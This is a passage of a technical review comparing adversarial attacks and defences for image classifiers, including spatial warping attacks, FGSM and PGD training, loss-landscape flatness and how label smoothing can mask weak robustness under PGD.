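| CIFAR-10, wide | FGSM | 5.04% | 7.61% | 31.66% |
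| CIFAR-10, wide | PGD | 14.9% | 13.90% | 31.6% |

stAdv succeeded at least twice as often as FGSM on every network, and about 13 times as often on the PGD-trained network C. Ensemble adversarial training, which computes some of its training images on other networks, did not close the gap either, with stAdv success rates from 28.82% to 48.07%. All the same, success fell from about 99% on undefended networks to between 28% and 50%, which looks like substantial protection from training that never included a warped image. Whether it is real protection depends on how the warped images were made.

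### Signs that the warped images were transferred

An attacker can compute a warp on the adversarially trained network, or compute it on an undefended network and hope that it transfers. Xiao and colleagues write that they generated examples in the white-box setting and then tested defences against "these samples". This could describe either procedure, though much of the evidence suggests that they transferred the examples from an undefended network.

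Mądry and colleagues computed FGSM images on undefended CIFAR-10 networks and tested them on PGD-trained networks of the same design. The simple network misclassified 22.9% of them and the wide one 14.4%, close to the 22.8% and 14.9% in the table. When they computed FGSM images on the PGD-trained networks directly, the error rates were 48.3% and 43.9%.

The C&W column is consistent with the same interpretation. A direct 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss made Mądry and colleagues' wide PGD-trained network misclassify 53.2% of images, while Xiao and colleagues report 13.90%. Xiao and colleagues' figure is close to the 12.7% of unaltered images that Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified, so the C&W images may have caused hardly any additional errors.

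The FGSM-trained rows fit the transfer explanation less well. FGSM images transferred from undefended networks fooled Mądry and colleagues' FGSM-trained networks 35.8% and 46.3% of the time, compared with 13.10% and 5.04% in this table. The two papers may have trained on FGSM differently, for example by mixing in different shares of unaltered images, but that is a guess. Transfer is still the likelier explanation for the table as a whole, but it is not certain.

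Later experiments that attacked trained networks directly found much less protection. In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) ran stAdv against ResNet-32 networks for CIFAR-10, replacing L-BFGS with 300 steps of the Adam optimiser. Accuracy under attack was 0.9% for an undefended network and 16.0% for one trained on ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. The trained network scored 17.8% when the attack ran for only 100 steps, so running it for more than 300 might lower accuracy slightly below 16.0%.

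*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* reports a worse result for a larger network, ResNet-50. After ℓ∞ training, its accuracy was 49.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 4.8% under stAdv. On ImageNet-100, the corresponding figures were 55.7% under pixel attacks of 4/255 and 4.6% under stAdv at the 0.05 limit. Both papers limit how far a pixel can move, which should, if anything, make their attacks weaker than the original stAdv.

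Xiao and colleagues' test of a different defence shows how much the attack procedure can matter. They blurred the attacked images by replacing each pixel with the average of a 3 by 3 square. Blurring restored accuracy to around 70% on FGSM images but only to about 45–50% on CIFAR-10 images warped by stAdv, probably because a displaced edge is still displaced after blurring. When they built the blur into the network and ran stAdv on the combination, the success rate returned to nearly 100%. If the warped images in the main table were transferred, the 49.19% for the PGD-trained ResNet-32 greatly understates what a direct attack could achieve.

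### Why PGD training had no advantage

PGD training is far better than FGSM training against pixel attacks that use the network's gradients, but the stAdv results show no such advantage. The PGD-trained version did worse than the FGSM-trained version on ResNet-32, by 5.8 points, and on network A, by 15.8 points. On the other three networks it did better by 2.3 points or less. Xiao and colleagues don't report the spread across training runs, so the small differences could be due to chance.

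The main reason is probably that FGSM and PGD only make changes within the ℓ∞ ball. On CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.3 pixels across a sharp edge changes pixel values by far more than the ball allows, so PGD never reaches it, even though it searches more thoroughly than FGSM.

The argument needs a qualification on MNIST, where the budget of 0.3 is so large that the ball contains any purely horizontal or vertical move of up to 0.3 pixels, even between pure black and pure white. PGD-trained MNIST networks rarely fail inside the ball (Mądry and colleagues measured 89.3% accuracy under their strongest PGD attack), so most of the warps that fooled these networks must have been larger than 0.3 pixels.

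Transferring the attack would also hide some of PGD training's advantage. In Mądry and colleagues' tests, the PGD-trained wide network's lead over the FGSM-trained one shrank from 45.8 to 29.5 points when the PGD images came from an undefended network. Warps computed on an undefended network are not tailored to the particular weaknesses of an FGSM-trained one. A direct stAdv attack might find them, but neither *Functional Adversarial Attacks* nor *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* includes an FGSM-trained network.

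The networks' mistakes on unaltered images also complicate the comparison. The low C&W rates suggest that the table counts every misclassified image as a success for the attack, including these mistakes, and PGD training causes more of them. Xiao and colleagues do not report clean accuracy after adversarial training, but the error rates of Mądry and colleagues' networks on unaltered images give a rough idea of it.

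Subtracting these rates from the stAdv column leaves 30.8% for the FGSM-trained ResNet-32 and 28.6% for the PGD-trained one. For the wide networks it leaves 22.0% and 18.9%. By this estimate, PGD training is two or three points better on CIFAR-10, which is much smaller than its lead under the PGD attack. The error rates come from another paper's networks, so the estimate shows only that PGD training's apparent disadvantage on ResNet-32 may come from lower clean accuracy.

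None of the networks in Xiao and colleagues' table had been trained on stAdv. The results measure how well training on pixel changes carries over to warped images, but they don't show how robust a network could become if it were trained on warped images.

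## One network fine-tuned on each of the three attacks

In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the same small network on FGSM, PGD and stAdv images in turn. This short workshop paper is the most direct comparison of the three attacks, but its design makes some of the results hard to interpret.

### The experiment and its results

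Prabhu and colleagues first trained a ResNet-32 on unaltered CIFAR-10 images until it converged. They then made one FGSM version of every training image, added these to the originals, and trained the network for another 200 epochs on the doubled dataset. They did the same with PGD and with stAdv, starting each time from the same trained network. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success. The table gives accuracy on the test images.

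| Images added in fine-tuning | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stAdv | 91.05% | 55.84% | 52.98% | 25.49% |
| PGD | 87.34% | 60.52% | 51.20% | 13.85% |
| FGSM | 90.11% | 75.23% | 12.11% | 0.0% |
| None | 92.64% | 16.88% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The FGSM-tuned network did well against FGSM and badly against PGD, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, and stAdv fooled it on every image. The PGD-tuned network resisted both pixel attacks but lost 5.3 points of clean accuracy. The stAdv-tuned network lost only 1.6 points and had the best accuracy under both PGD and stAdv. Prabhu and colleagues conclude that stAdv is the most promising of the three for accuracy and generalisation.

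The 52.98% result is odd because the stAdv-tuned network, which had never trained on a pixel attack, resisted PGD slightly better than the network tuned on PGD images. Either training on warped images gives a network some general robustness, or tuning on those PGD images was a poor form of PGD training, or the PGD test was weak.

### Fixed and freshly generated images

In the adversarial training described so far, the attack usually runs again on every batch, against the network as it is at that moment. Prabhu and colleagues ran it once per image. If θ₀ stands for the parameters of the network they attacked and δ₀ for the change the attack found, fine-tuning minimises

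$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\tfrac12 L(\theta,x,y)+\tfrac12 L(\theta,x+\delta_0,y)\Big]$$

The parameters θ change during fine-tuning, but δ₀ stays the same. The network only has to classify two fixed versions of each image correctly, and the objective does not include a search for new harmful perturbations.

Fine-tuning on a stored perturbation can make a classifier easier to attack. Suppose a linear classifier scores two pixel values as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where a higher score favours the correct label, and its weights are (1, 0.5). The most damaging change in the ℓ∞ ball is (−ε, −ε), which lowers the score by 1.5ε. Suppose that fine-tuning on this stored change moves the weights to (1, −1). The stored change now has no effect on the score, because its two parts cancel, but a fresh attack would choose (−ε, +ε) and lower the score by 2ε rather than 1.5ε.

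A deep network has many ways to memorise the perturbations in its training images, and over 200 epochs it sees each stored image 200 times. Prabhu and colleagues warn that fine-tuned models can memorise perturbations. One advantage of fixed images is that the network can't make them easier by distorting its loss surface. The transferred images in ensemble adversarial training share this advantage.

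Fixed images also require much less computation. With ten-step PGD, fine-tuning takes ten forward-backward passes per original image to make the altered copy, then two passes per epoch, for a total of 410 over 200 epochs. Generating new PGD-10 images every epoch and training only on those would take 2,200. Because the images are fixed, the PGD row of the table measures something different from PGD training as Mądry and colleagues defined it. It probably understates what PGD training can do, and the same may be true of the stAdv row.

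Prabhu and colleagues fine-tuned a trained network because they wanted to know how much robustness they could add to an existing model. They caution that training from scratch might give different results.

### Structural similarity

Prabhu and colleagues also measured how far each attack had moved the images from their originals. They used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images through small windows instead of pixel by pixel. For one window of the original x and the altered image x′, its usual form is

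$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'}+C_1)(2\sigma_{xx'}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{x'}^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{x'}^2+C_2)}$$

μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ² is the variance, which measures contrast, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which measures whether light and dark fall in the same places in both windows. The small constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable in dark or uniform windows. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows. Prabhu and colleagues report 1 − SSIM, so a larger number means a bigger difference.

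| Attack | Average 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.049344 |
| PGD | 0.008206 |
| stAdv | 0.002801 |

By this measure, the FGSM images were about six times as far from the originals as the PGD images and about 18 times as far as the stAdv images. These ratios depend heavily on the attack budgets. If a change leaves the mean brightness of a window alone and has no relation to the picture in it, the formula reduces to

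$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{s^2}{2\sigma_x^2+s^2+C_2}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the change. Take a window with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the usual C₂ of 0.0009. A change of 8/255 up or down at each pixel gives a distance of 0.045, close to the reported average for FGSM. Halving the change cuts the distance to about 0.012, so a smaller budget alone could have brought FGSM near the value for PGD.

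In a completely uniform window, the same change of 8/255 gives a distance of 0.52, because there is no contrast to hide it. Pixel attacks alter uniform areas, which stAdv cannot do, so stAdv scores better on SSIM for a reason that has little to do with the damage it does. SSIM also doesn't directly measure what people notice, unlike the human judgements in the previous section.

### Uncertain budgets and targets

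Prabhu and colleagues report testing with FGSM at a radius of 8/255, PGD at a radius of 1/255 with ten iterations, and stAdv at a radius of 0.3/64. If these settings are as stated, FGSM could change each pixel value eight times as much as PGD could, and a PGD accuracy of about 50% would be much less impressive than the same accuracy at 8/255.

The SSIM distances suggest that 1/255 was the size of each PGD step rather than the limit on the total change. If the total change had been limited to 1/255, the simplified formula would put the PGD images at least 31 times closer to the originals than the FGSM images, but the reported ratio is six. Ten steps of 1/255 can change a pixel value by up to 10/255, and steps that partly cancel would leave a smaller typical change, which fits the reported ratio better. This inference assumes that the training and test images had the same settings.

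The stAdv radius of 0.3/64 is just as unclear, because Prabhu and colleagues give no unit for it. It could mean about 0.005 of a pixel, or 0.15 of a pixel if it is a fraction of the width of a CIFAR-10 image.

They also do not state which network the test attacks targeted. The attacks could have run against each fine-tuned network directly, or against the original network, with the same altered images then given to all four. Their accuracy figures provide evidence for both:

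- If the PGD budget was near 8/255 and the attack was direct, the stAdv-tuned network, at 52.98%, beat the simple network that Mądry and colleagues trained on fresh PGD images, which scored 43.7% under PGD-20. That is hard to believe of a network that had never seen a pixel attack. Transferred images would explain it more easily.
- Under stAdv, the PGD-tuned network scored 13.85%. This is close to the 16.0% that Laidlaw and Feizi measured when they attacked an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-32 directly, and far from the roughly 51% implied by Xiao and colleagues' table, which probably used transferred warps. The stAdv column therefore looks like a direct attack.

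Prabhu and colleagues consider their results consistent with those of Xiao and colleagues. The order of the networks is partly similar, but the PGD-trained network's accuracy under stAdv differs by about 37 points between the two tests, which shows that they were not equivalent.

Each row also comes from only one network. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (Wu, Xia and Wang, 2020) reports standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.39 points over five runs for fresh PGD training of a larger network. If fine-tuning on fixed images varied as little, the stAdv-tuned network would probably still lead under PGD if the experiment were repeated, since its lead is 1.8 points. But no one has measured that variation here, and repeating the experiment would not show which network the attack targeted. The FGSM-tuned network's failure against PGD is better supported, because the gap is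 about 40 points and larger experiments found the same thing.

### How to draw a loss landscape

The main purpose of the experiment was to see how adversarial training changes the loss landscape, or how the loss varies with the network's weights. Many researchers expect a network in a wide, flat valley to do better on new images than one in a narrow, steep valley. The valley for new images is slightly shifted from the one for the training images, and a small shift raises the loss only a little in a flat valley.

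A ResNet-32 has hundreds of thousands of weights, so a plot can show only a thin slice of its landscape. Prabhu and colleagues picked two directions in the space of weights, d₁ and d₂, and plotted

$$f(a,b)=L(\theta^*+a\,d_1+b\,d_2)$$

where θ* is the trained network and a and b are the distances moved. At a = b = 0 the plot shows the loss of the trained network itself.

Plots of different networks are comparable only if a step of a given length means the same thing in each. In many networks, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves every output unchanged. A step of fixed length is then small compared with the enlarged weights and large compared with the reduced ones, so the same network can look flat or sharp. Filter normalisation corrects for this by rescaling each direction, one filter at a time:

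$$d_{i,j}\leftarrow \frac{d_{i,j}}{\|d_{i,j}\|}\,\|\theta_{i,j}\|$$

Here θᵢⱼ is filter j in layer i, dᵢⱼ is the matching part of the direction, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squares. After rescaling, moving 0.1 along a direction changes every filter by 10% of its norm.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) show in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* that an uncorrected measure can be misleading. In an adversarially trained network whose steepest curvature was 1,990, doubling the weights of the convolutional layers reduced that curvature to 505 and halving them raised it to 7,936, but robust accuracy stayed the same.

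### The landscapes of the four networks

Prabhu and colleagues expected adversarial training to flatten the landscape, but it seemed to sharpen it. The network trained only on unaltered images had the smoothest landscape. Among the fine-tuned networks, the FGSM-tuned one had the sharpest, followed by the PGD-tuned one and then the stAdv-tuned one. Prabhu and colleagues take this as support for the view that adversarial training harms generalisation to ordinary images.

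Clean accuracy only partly matched the smoothness of the landscape. The PGD-tuned network had a smoother landscape than the FGSM-tuned one but was 2.8 points less accurate on unaltered images. The comparison also lacks a control for training time. The fine-tuned networks were trained for 200 more epochs than the original, and longer training can sharpen a landscape by itself. Fine-tuning a fourth copy for 200 epochs on unaltered images would have separated the effect of the attacks from that of the extra training.

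Prabhu and colleagues also report a positive correlation between smoothness and structural similarity, since the attack that changed the images least gave the smoothest landscape. With only three attacks, this is very weak evidence, because two unrelated rankings of three items agree completely one time in six. They judged smoothness by eye rather than calculating a value for it.

Even if the pattern is real, the size of the perturbations could explain it without any special property of spatial attacks. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier under an ℓ2 limit and derived the curvature of its loss at the best weights w:

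$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\|\delta_n\|_2}{\|w\|_2}$$

where δₙ is the change to training image n. Larger perturbations give a sharper landscape. Random noise has a much weaker effect, because it doesn't consistently push the loss upwards.

The proof is narrow because it assumes that the gradient is zero for every image separately. With finite weights, that can happen only if each perturbation is as long as the image itself. A mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 28, while a change of 8/255 to every value has a length of 1.7. The experiments are more convincing. Yamada and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with perturbations of different sizes and again found that larger ones gave sharper landscapes. Prabhu and colleagues would have needed to match the perturbation sizes across attacks to show that the type of attack matters.

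### Later work on flatness

Wu and colleagues object to how Prabhu and colleagues and an earlier study, *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018), drew their landscapes. They say both studies computed adversarial images once, on the trained network, and reused them at every point of the plot. Fixed training images have the same problem. In the two-pixel example, the change stored at weights (1, 0.5) does no harm at weights (1, −1), although a fresh attack there does more harm than before. Fixed images therefore make the landscape away from the centre look flatter than it is.

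This error cannot easily explain why the adversarially trained networks looked sharper than the original one, because it would tend to make them look less sharp. But it could have changed the order of the three fine-tuned networks, since images from one attack may lose their effect faster than images from another as the weights change.

Wu and colleagues instead ran a new PGD attack at every point. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for 200 epochs and drew its landscape every 20 epochs. The landscape stayed flat until about epoch 103, when robust accuracy on the test images peaked. It then became sharper as the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images (the robust generalisation gap) grew to 41 points. This is the robust overfitting that Rice and colleagues had described. The pattern held for other architectures, datasets and learning-rate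 schedules.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is designed to flatten the loss landscape. It finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss on the attacked images, and trains the network to do well even with that change. Under PGD-20, accuracy rose from 52.79% to 55.39% at the best epoch and from 44.44% to 54.73% at the last. Clean accuracy at the best epoch fell from 85.57% to 82.00%. Flattening the landscape directly gives better evidence that flatness helps robustness than comparing plots does, but flatness alone isn't sufficient. Random weight changes large enough to flatten the landscape lowered robust accuracy, because the network could no longer fit its training images well.

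Stutz and colleagues replaced visual judgement with a number. Using the worst-case loss W from the min-max objective, their average-case measure is

$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[W(\theta+\nu,x,y)\big]-W(\theta,x,y)$$

averaged over test images, where ν is a random change of up to half the size of each layer's weights. A lower F means a flatter landscape. For every ν, they run a new attack on the changed network. Across many adversarially trained networks, F had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images. When they measured flatness with unaltered images instead, the correlation was only 0.27.

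They also found that plots do not reliably show how flat a loss landscape is. Training with smaller batches made a network more robust but did not make its landscape look flatter, and the AWP network looked flat in random directions but very sharp in the worst ones. Part of the 0.85 may reflect confidence, since a network with larger logits tends to have both a higher loss on its mistakes and larger changes in loss when its weights change. Flatness is less closely related to robust accuracy. The flattest of their main models misclassified 58.6% of images under AutoAttack, while a slightly less flat one, trained with extra unlabelled images, misclassified 48.9%.

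These findings are compatible with much of what Prabhu and colleagues saw. Adversarial training can produce a sharper landscape than ordinary training, but among adversarially trained networks, flatter ones still tend to be more robust. Of their three fine-tuned networks, the one tuned on FGSM had the sharpest landscape and the lowest accuracy under PGD and stAdv, while the one tuned on stAdv had the smoothest landscape and the highest accuracy. The exception was the network trained only on unaltered images, which had the smoothest landscape of all but no resistance to either attack.

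*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) looks at flatness with respect to the image instead of the weights. It proves a bound on the robust generalisation gap that grows with the steepest slope of the loss near each image, averaged over the whole data distribution. Training flattens the loss around the training images but not around new ones, and the paper attributes robust overfitting to this difference. The bound is little guide to actual accuracy because it shrinks very slowly with more data, as N^(−1/(D + 2)), where N is the number of training images and D is the number of input values. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and 3,072 input values, that factor is 0.996, so the data hardly tighten the bound.

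*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial examples often lie in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. A small change to such an image barely alters the loss, because the network keeps giving the same wrong answer.

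## Training on flow attacks with a fixed limit on displacement

Prabhu and colleagues trained their network on one stored warp of each image. Computing new warps throughout training requires an attack fast enough to run on every batch. In *Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) designed such an attack and trained networks on it, alone and together with a pixel attack.

stAdv was unsuitable for two reasons. Its L-BFGS solver is too slow to run on every batch, and without a fixed budget the inner maximisation has no definite set to search. Grid search, which other researchers had used to find damaging rotations and shifts, works for two or three numbers but not for the 2,048 in a CIFAR-10 flow field.

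### The limit and the vector step

Zhang and Wang limit the length of every displacement vector:

$$\max_i \sqrt{\Delta u_i^2+\Delta v_i^2}\ \le\ \varepsilon_s$$

They set εₛ to about 1% of the image width, or 0.3 pixels on CIFAR-10, as a compromise between image quality and attack strength. Their attack has no smoothness penalty, so neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions. As the limit approaches one pixel, the warped images look less like the originals.

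The attack chooses its step by the same reasoning as FGSM. Let hᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the displacement vector of pixel i. If each vector changes by a small amount dᵢ, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products hᵢ · dᵢ. Each vector has its own limit, so the attack can maximise each product separately, and a product is largest when dᵢ points the same way as hᵢ. The best step of length α is therefore

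$$d_i=\alpha\,\frac{h_i}{\lVert h_i\rVert_2}$$

Zhang and Wang call this a generalised sign step, because dividing a single number by its absolute value leaves only its sign. If hᵢ is (0.3, 0.4), the normalised vector is (0.6, 0.8). Taking the sign of each component would give (1, 1), which points in a slightly different direction and is 1.4 times as long.

Normalising the gradient removes its size, so a pixel in an even patch moves as far as one at an edge, whereas stAdv's penalty keeps most of the movement near edges. The extra movement in even patches changes the image very little.

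The full attack runs as follows:

1. Give every pixel a random displacement within the limit.
2. Warp the original image with the current flow field and compute the gradient for each displacement vector.
3. Add a step of length α to each vector.
4. Shorten any vector longer than εₛ to εₛ. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

The displacements add up in the flow field, and step 2 always warps the original image. Warping the previous result would blur it further, because bilinear interpolation averages neighbouring pixels. Suppose an image has a single white pixel with value 1 on a black background. If one step moves everything 0.15 pixels to the right and the next moves it back, the displacements cancel and the pixel keeps its value of 1. Warping the image twice would lower the pixel's value to 0.745 and leave grey pixels of about 0.13 on either side.

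With 20 steps, the attack reduced an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 95.6% to 0.1%.

### Combining warps with pixel changes

Joint training lets the attacker warp an image and then change its pixel values. If T(x, f) is the image x warped by the flow field f, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{f,\,\delta}\ L\big(\theta,\ T(x,f)+\delta,\ y\big)\Big]$$

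where f must stay within the displacement limit and δ within the pixel budget. The attacker can use both budgets in full, so the set of allowed changes includes pure warps, pure pixel changes and mixtures of the two.

Zhang and Wang search this set with a double-pass method. In each step, the first pass computes the gradient for the flow field and updates the field. The second pass warps the original image with the updated flow field, adds the current pixel changes, and computes a new gradient to update them.

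The attack takes more computation because each step needs two forward-backward passes. With the five steps that Zhang and Wang used in multi-step training, each parameter update takes 11 passes, compared with eight for seven-step PGD training. They also trained for 300 epochs instead of 100 when the training included spatial attacks.

### Multi-step training on CIFAR-10

Zhang and Wang trained wide residual networks with a pixel budget of 8/255 and a displacement limit of 0.3 pixels, then tested them at the same limits. Every test attack except FGSM took 20 steps. In the table of accuracies, "Both" means the combined attack.

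| Training | Unaltered | Spatial | FGSM | PGD-20 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 95.6% | 0.1% | 36.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pixel (PGD-7) | 85.7% | 45.6% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 11.6% |
| Spatial | 91.0% | 70.8% | 57.0% | 18.7% | 13.4% |
| Joint | 76.4% | 60.2% | 55.8% | 50.4% | 29.6% |

Pixel training raised accuracy under the spatial attack from 0.1% to 45.6%. This may be partly because many small warps stay within the pixel budget. A horizontal move of 0.3 pixels changes a pixel's value by 0.3 times its difference from its neighbour, so the change stays within 8 levels wherever the two pixels differ by less than about 27. Zhang and Wang also conclude that the two kinds of attack partly overlap. Pixel training also raised accuracy against warps on their other datasets, from 0.0% to 24.6% on CIFAR-100 and from 7.3% to 76.7% on SVHN.

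The 45.6% is much higher than the 16.0% and 4.8% that other ℓ∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks scored under stAdv. Larger displacements and more attack steps could explain the lower scores, since Zhang and Wang found that accuracy fell as either increased.

Spatial training kept 5.3 points more clean accuracy than pixel training and did much better against spatial attacks, but it gave far less protection against PGD. Joint training did best under the combined attack, but clean accuracy was 9.3 points lower than with pixel training, and accuracy under the spatial attack was 10.6 points lower than with spatial training alone.

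The jointly trained network also scored 5.5 points higher under PGD-20 than the network trained only on PGD. This is surprising, because the jointly trained network also had to learn to resist warps. The training labels could also explain the gain. Zhang and Wang's joint training procedure aims the attack at a randomly chosen wrong label and uses label smoothing, and they do not restrict either technique to one-step training.

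Changing the labels can produce a gain of this size by itself. Wang and Zhang applied a related label change to seven-step PGD training in their earlier paper, *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018). Accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 47.6% to 53.2% with the same training attack.

### Why two spatially trained networks scored so differently under PGD

Zhang and Wang's spatially trained network was 18.7% accurate under PGD-20, whereas the stAdv-tuned network of Prabhu and colleagues was 52.98% accurate under ten-step PGD. The latter network was smaller and trained differently, by fine-tuning on fixed warps mixed with unaltered images, but it is hard to see why these differences would make it nearly three times as accurate under PGD.

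The FGSM results suggest that the tests differed more than the networks did. Under FGSM at 8/255, the two networks scored almost the same, 57.0% and 55.84%. Switching to PGD lowered accuracy by 38.3 points for Zhang and Wang's network but only 2.9 for the other. PGD is usually much stronger than FGSM against a network trained on neither, so the PGD test in the fine-tuning experiment was probably weak. If that test used images computed on the original network, that would also explain why the original network scored 0.0% on them.

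In independent tests, spatial training defended even less well against pixel attacks. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, a ResNet-50 trained on stAdv scored 53.9% under stAdv but 0.1% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet-100, the figures were 65.3% and 2.6%, with AutoAttack limited to 4/255. Zhang and Wang's 18.7% may be too high, because PGD-20 is a weaker test than AutoAttack.

### The one-step results

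Zhang and Wang also trained networks with one-step attacks. For the pixel version they used their earlier Bilateral method, which changes both the image and its label. It starts from a random point in the ℓ∞ ball and takes one step towards the most confusing class, the wrong label with the highest predicted probability.

The random start and the choice of target are meant to prevent label leaking and gradient masking. When Wang and Zhang trained a network on plain FGSM, it scored 99.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under seven-step PGD. A network trained with the random start and the new target scored 62.6% under FGSM and 48.4% under seven-step PGD. Under 20-step PGD it scored 43.4%, a few points below their PGD-trained network.

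The label change then raised the PGD-20 score to 55.3%. It moves some of the target probability from the correct label to the wrong labels, with larger shares going to those to which the network assigns lower probability. If all the wrong labels receive equal shares, this is ordinary label smoothing. With the main setting on CIFAR-10, equal shares would give the correct label a target of 50% and each wrong label about 5.6%.

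The results for one-step training look much better than those for multi-step training:

| Training | Unaltered | Spatial | FGSM | PGD-20 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel (Bilateral) | 91.1% | 53.7% | 90.5% | 58.4% | 35.8% |
| Spatial | 94.1% | 65.7% | 73.2% | 35.8% | 30.5% |
| Joint | 92.1% | 68.0% | 88.7% | 64.0% | 53.1% |

The reported accuracies, taken at face value, put the jointly trained network 15.7 points above its multi-step counterpart on unaltered images and 13.6 points above it under PGD-20. But the pixel-trained and jointly trained networks were almost as accurate on FGSM images as on unaltered ones, and their accuracy was 32.1 and 24.7 points lower under PGD-20 than under FGSM. In the multi-step versions, the drops were 10.0 and 5.4 points. High FGSM accuracy followed by a large drop is a sign of label leaking or gradient masking. Wang and Zhang had measured only about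 70% accuracy under FGSM for the Bilateral method, so the network in the joint training paper must have differed from theirs.

When Zhang and Wang increased PGD from 20 steps to 100, the jointly trained network's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 52.7%.

Networks trained with smaller pixel budgets, from 2/255 to 6/255, lost at most 1.3 points when the number of PGD steps increased. The best of them had trained on pixel changes of up to 2/255 and displacements of up to 0.1 pixels, yet it scored 67.5% under PGD-100 at 8/255. It would be odd for training on much smaller changes to give more protection than training at the test budget, so PGD may have been failing on these networks regardless of the number of steps.

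The evidence for the double-pass method comes from the same kind of one-step training. Zhang and Wang compared it with a single-pass version, which updates the warp and the pixel changes from one gradient, and with a cascade, which runs the two attacks as separate modules. Accuracy under PGD-20 was 64.0% for the double-pass network, 48.7% for the cascade and 32.6% for the single-pass network. The single-pass network was more accurate on FGSM images (95.5%) than on unaltered ones (91.8%), which is a clear sign of label leaking. No multi-step comparison shows whether the second pass is worth the extra computation.

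### AutoAttack and the Bilateral method

Croce and Hein later ran AutoAttack on two released Bilateral networks. The table compares them with an ordinary PGD-trained network and three related defences, all at 8/255. The middle column gives results for one component of AutoAttack, an improved version of PGD that maximises the cross-entropy loss.

| Defence | Originally reported | Improved PGD | AutoAttack |
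|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 57.23% | 56.64% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |

The newer defences all seemed more robust than PGD training at first, but turned out to be less robust. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (2019), also by Zhang and Wang, reports that feature scattering reaches 70.5% accuracy under PGD-20, 13.0 points above the Bilateral method.

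Of the two Bilateral networks, the second had the higher reported accuracy but the lower accuracy under AutoAttack. Its reported 66.9% is the score Wang and Zhang give for a network trained with a budget of 4/255, so this is probably another case in which training at a smaller budget only appeared to help.

The problem was the direction of the search. After 100 steps of the improved PGD, this network's accuracy was still 69.62%. The version that targets several wrong labels in turn, using a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, lowered it to 29.73%.

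Some of the usual checks would have missed this. Wang and Zhang found that attacks computed on other networks were weaker than direct ones, which they took as evidence against gradient masking. They had also run PGD with 1,000 steps on their best network, which still scored 61.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the second network's accuracy at 66.77%.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) explains how PGD can fail on such networks. An attack succeeds when the highest wrong logit overtakes the correct one, so a common attack loss is the difference between them. Suppose brightening a pixel lowers the correct logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong logit at a rate of 1. The difference moves in the attacker's favour at a rate of 2, so PGD brightens the pixel. If the correct logit soon levels off above the wrong one, the attack gets stuck. Darkening the pixel would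 have raised the wrong logit, which might eventually have overtaken the correct one.

They tested this on released networks from all four of the newer defences. PGD succeeded more often when it followed only the highest wrong logit than when it followed the difference. On an ordinary PGD-trained network, following only that logit succeeded less often, as expected of an attack that ignores half of the information. Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as a major cause of the imbalance.

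Label smoothing can make a network appear robust under PGD even without adversarial training. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a wide residual network on unaltered CIFAR-10 images with very strong smoothing, which gave the correct label a target of 19% and each wrong label 9%. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 74.83%, compared with 51.24% for a PGD-trained network. The improved PGD lowered its accuracy to 6.86%. An attack with 20 varied starting points lowered it to 0.15%, while the PGD-trained network scored 49.13% under the same attack.

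With ordinary labels, a larger gap between the correct logit and the others always lowers the training loss. With label smoothing, the loss is lowest when the gap equals the logarithm of the ratio between the correct class's target and each other class's target, which is only about 0.75 for Fu and colleagues' network. They suggest that PGD gets stuck in a bad direction on such a network, and that larger steps or new starting points help it escape. The protection against PGD became marked when their smoothing factor exceeded 0.3. The Bilateral method's 50% target corresponds to a factor of about 0.56, though the Bilateral networks were also trained on attacked images and kept some real robustness.

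### Which of the joint training results are credible

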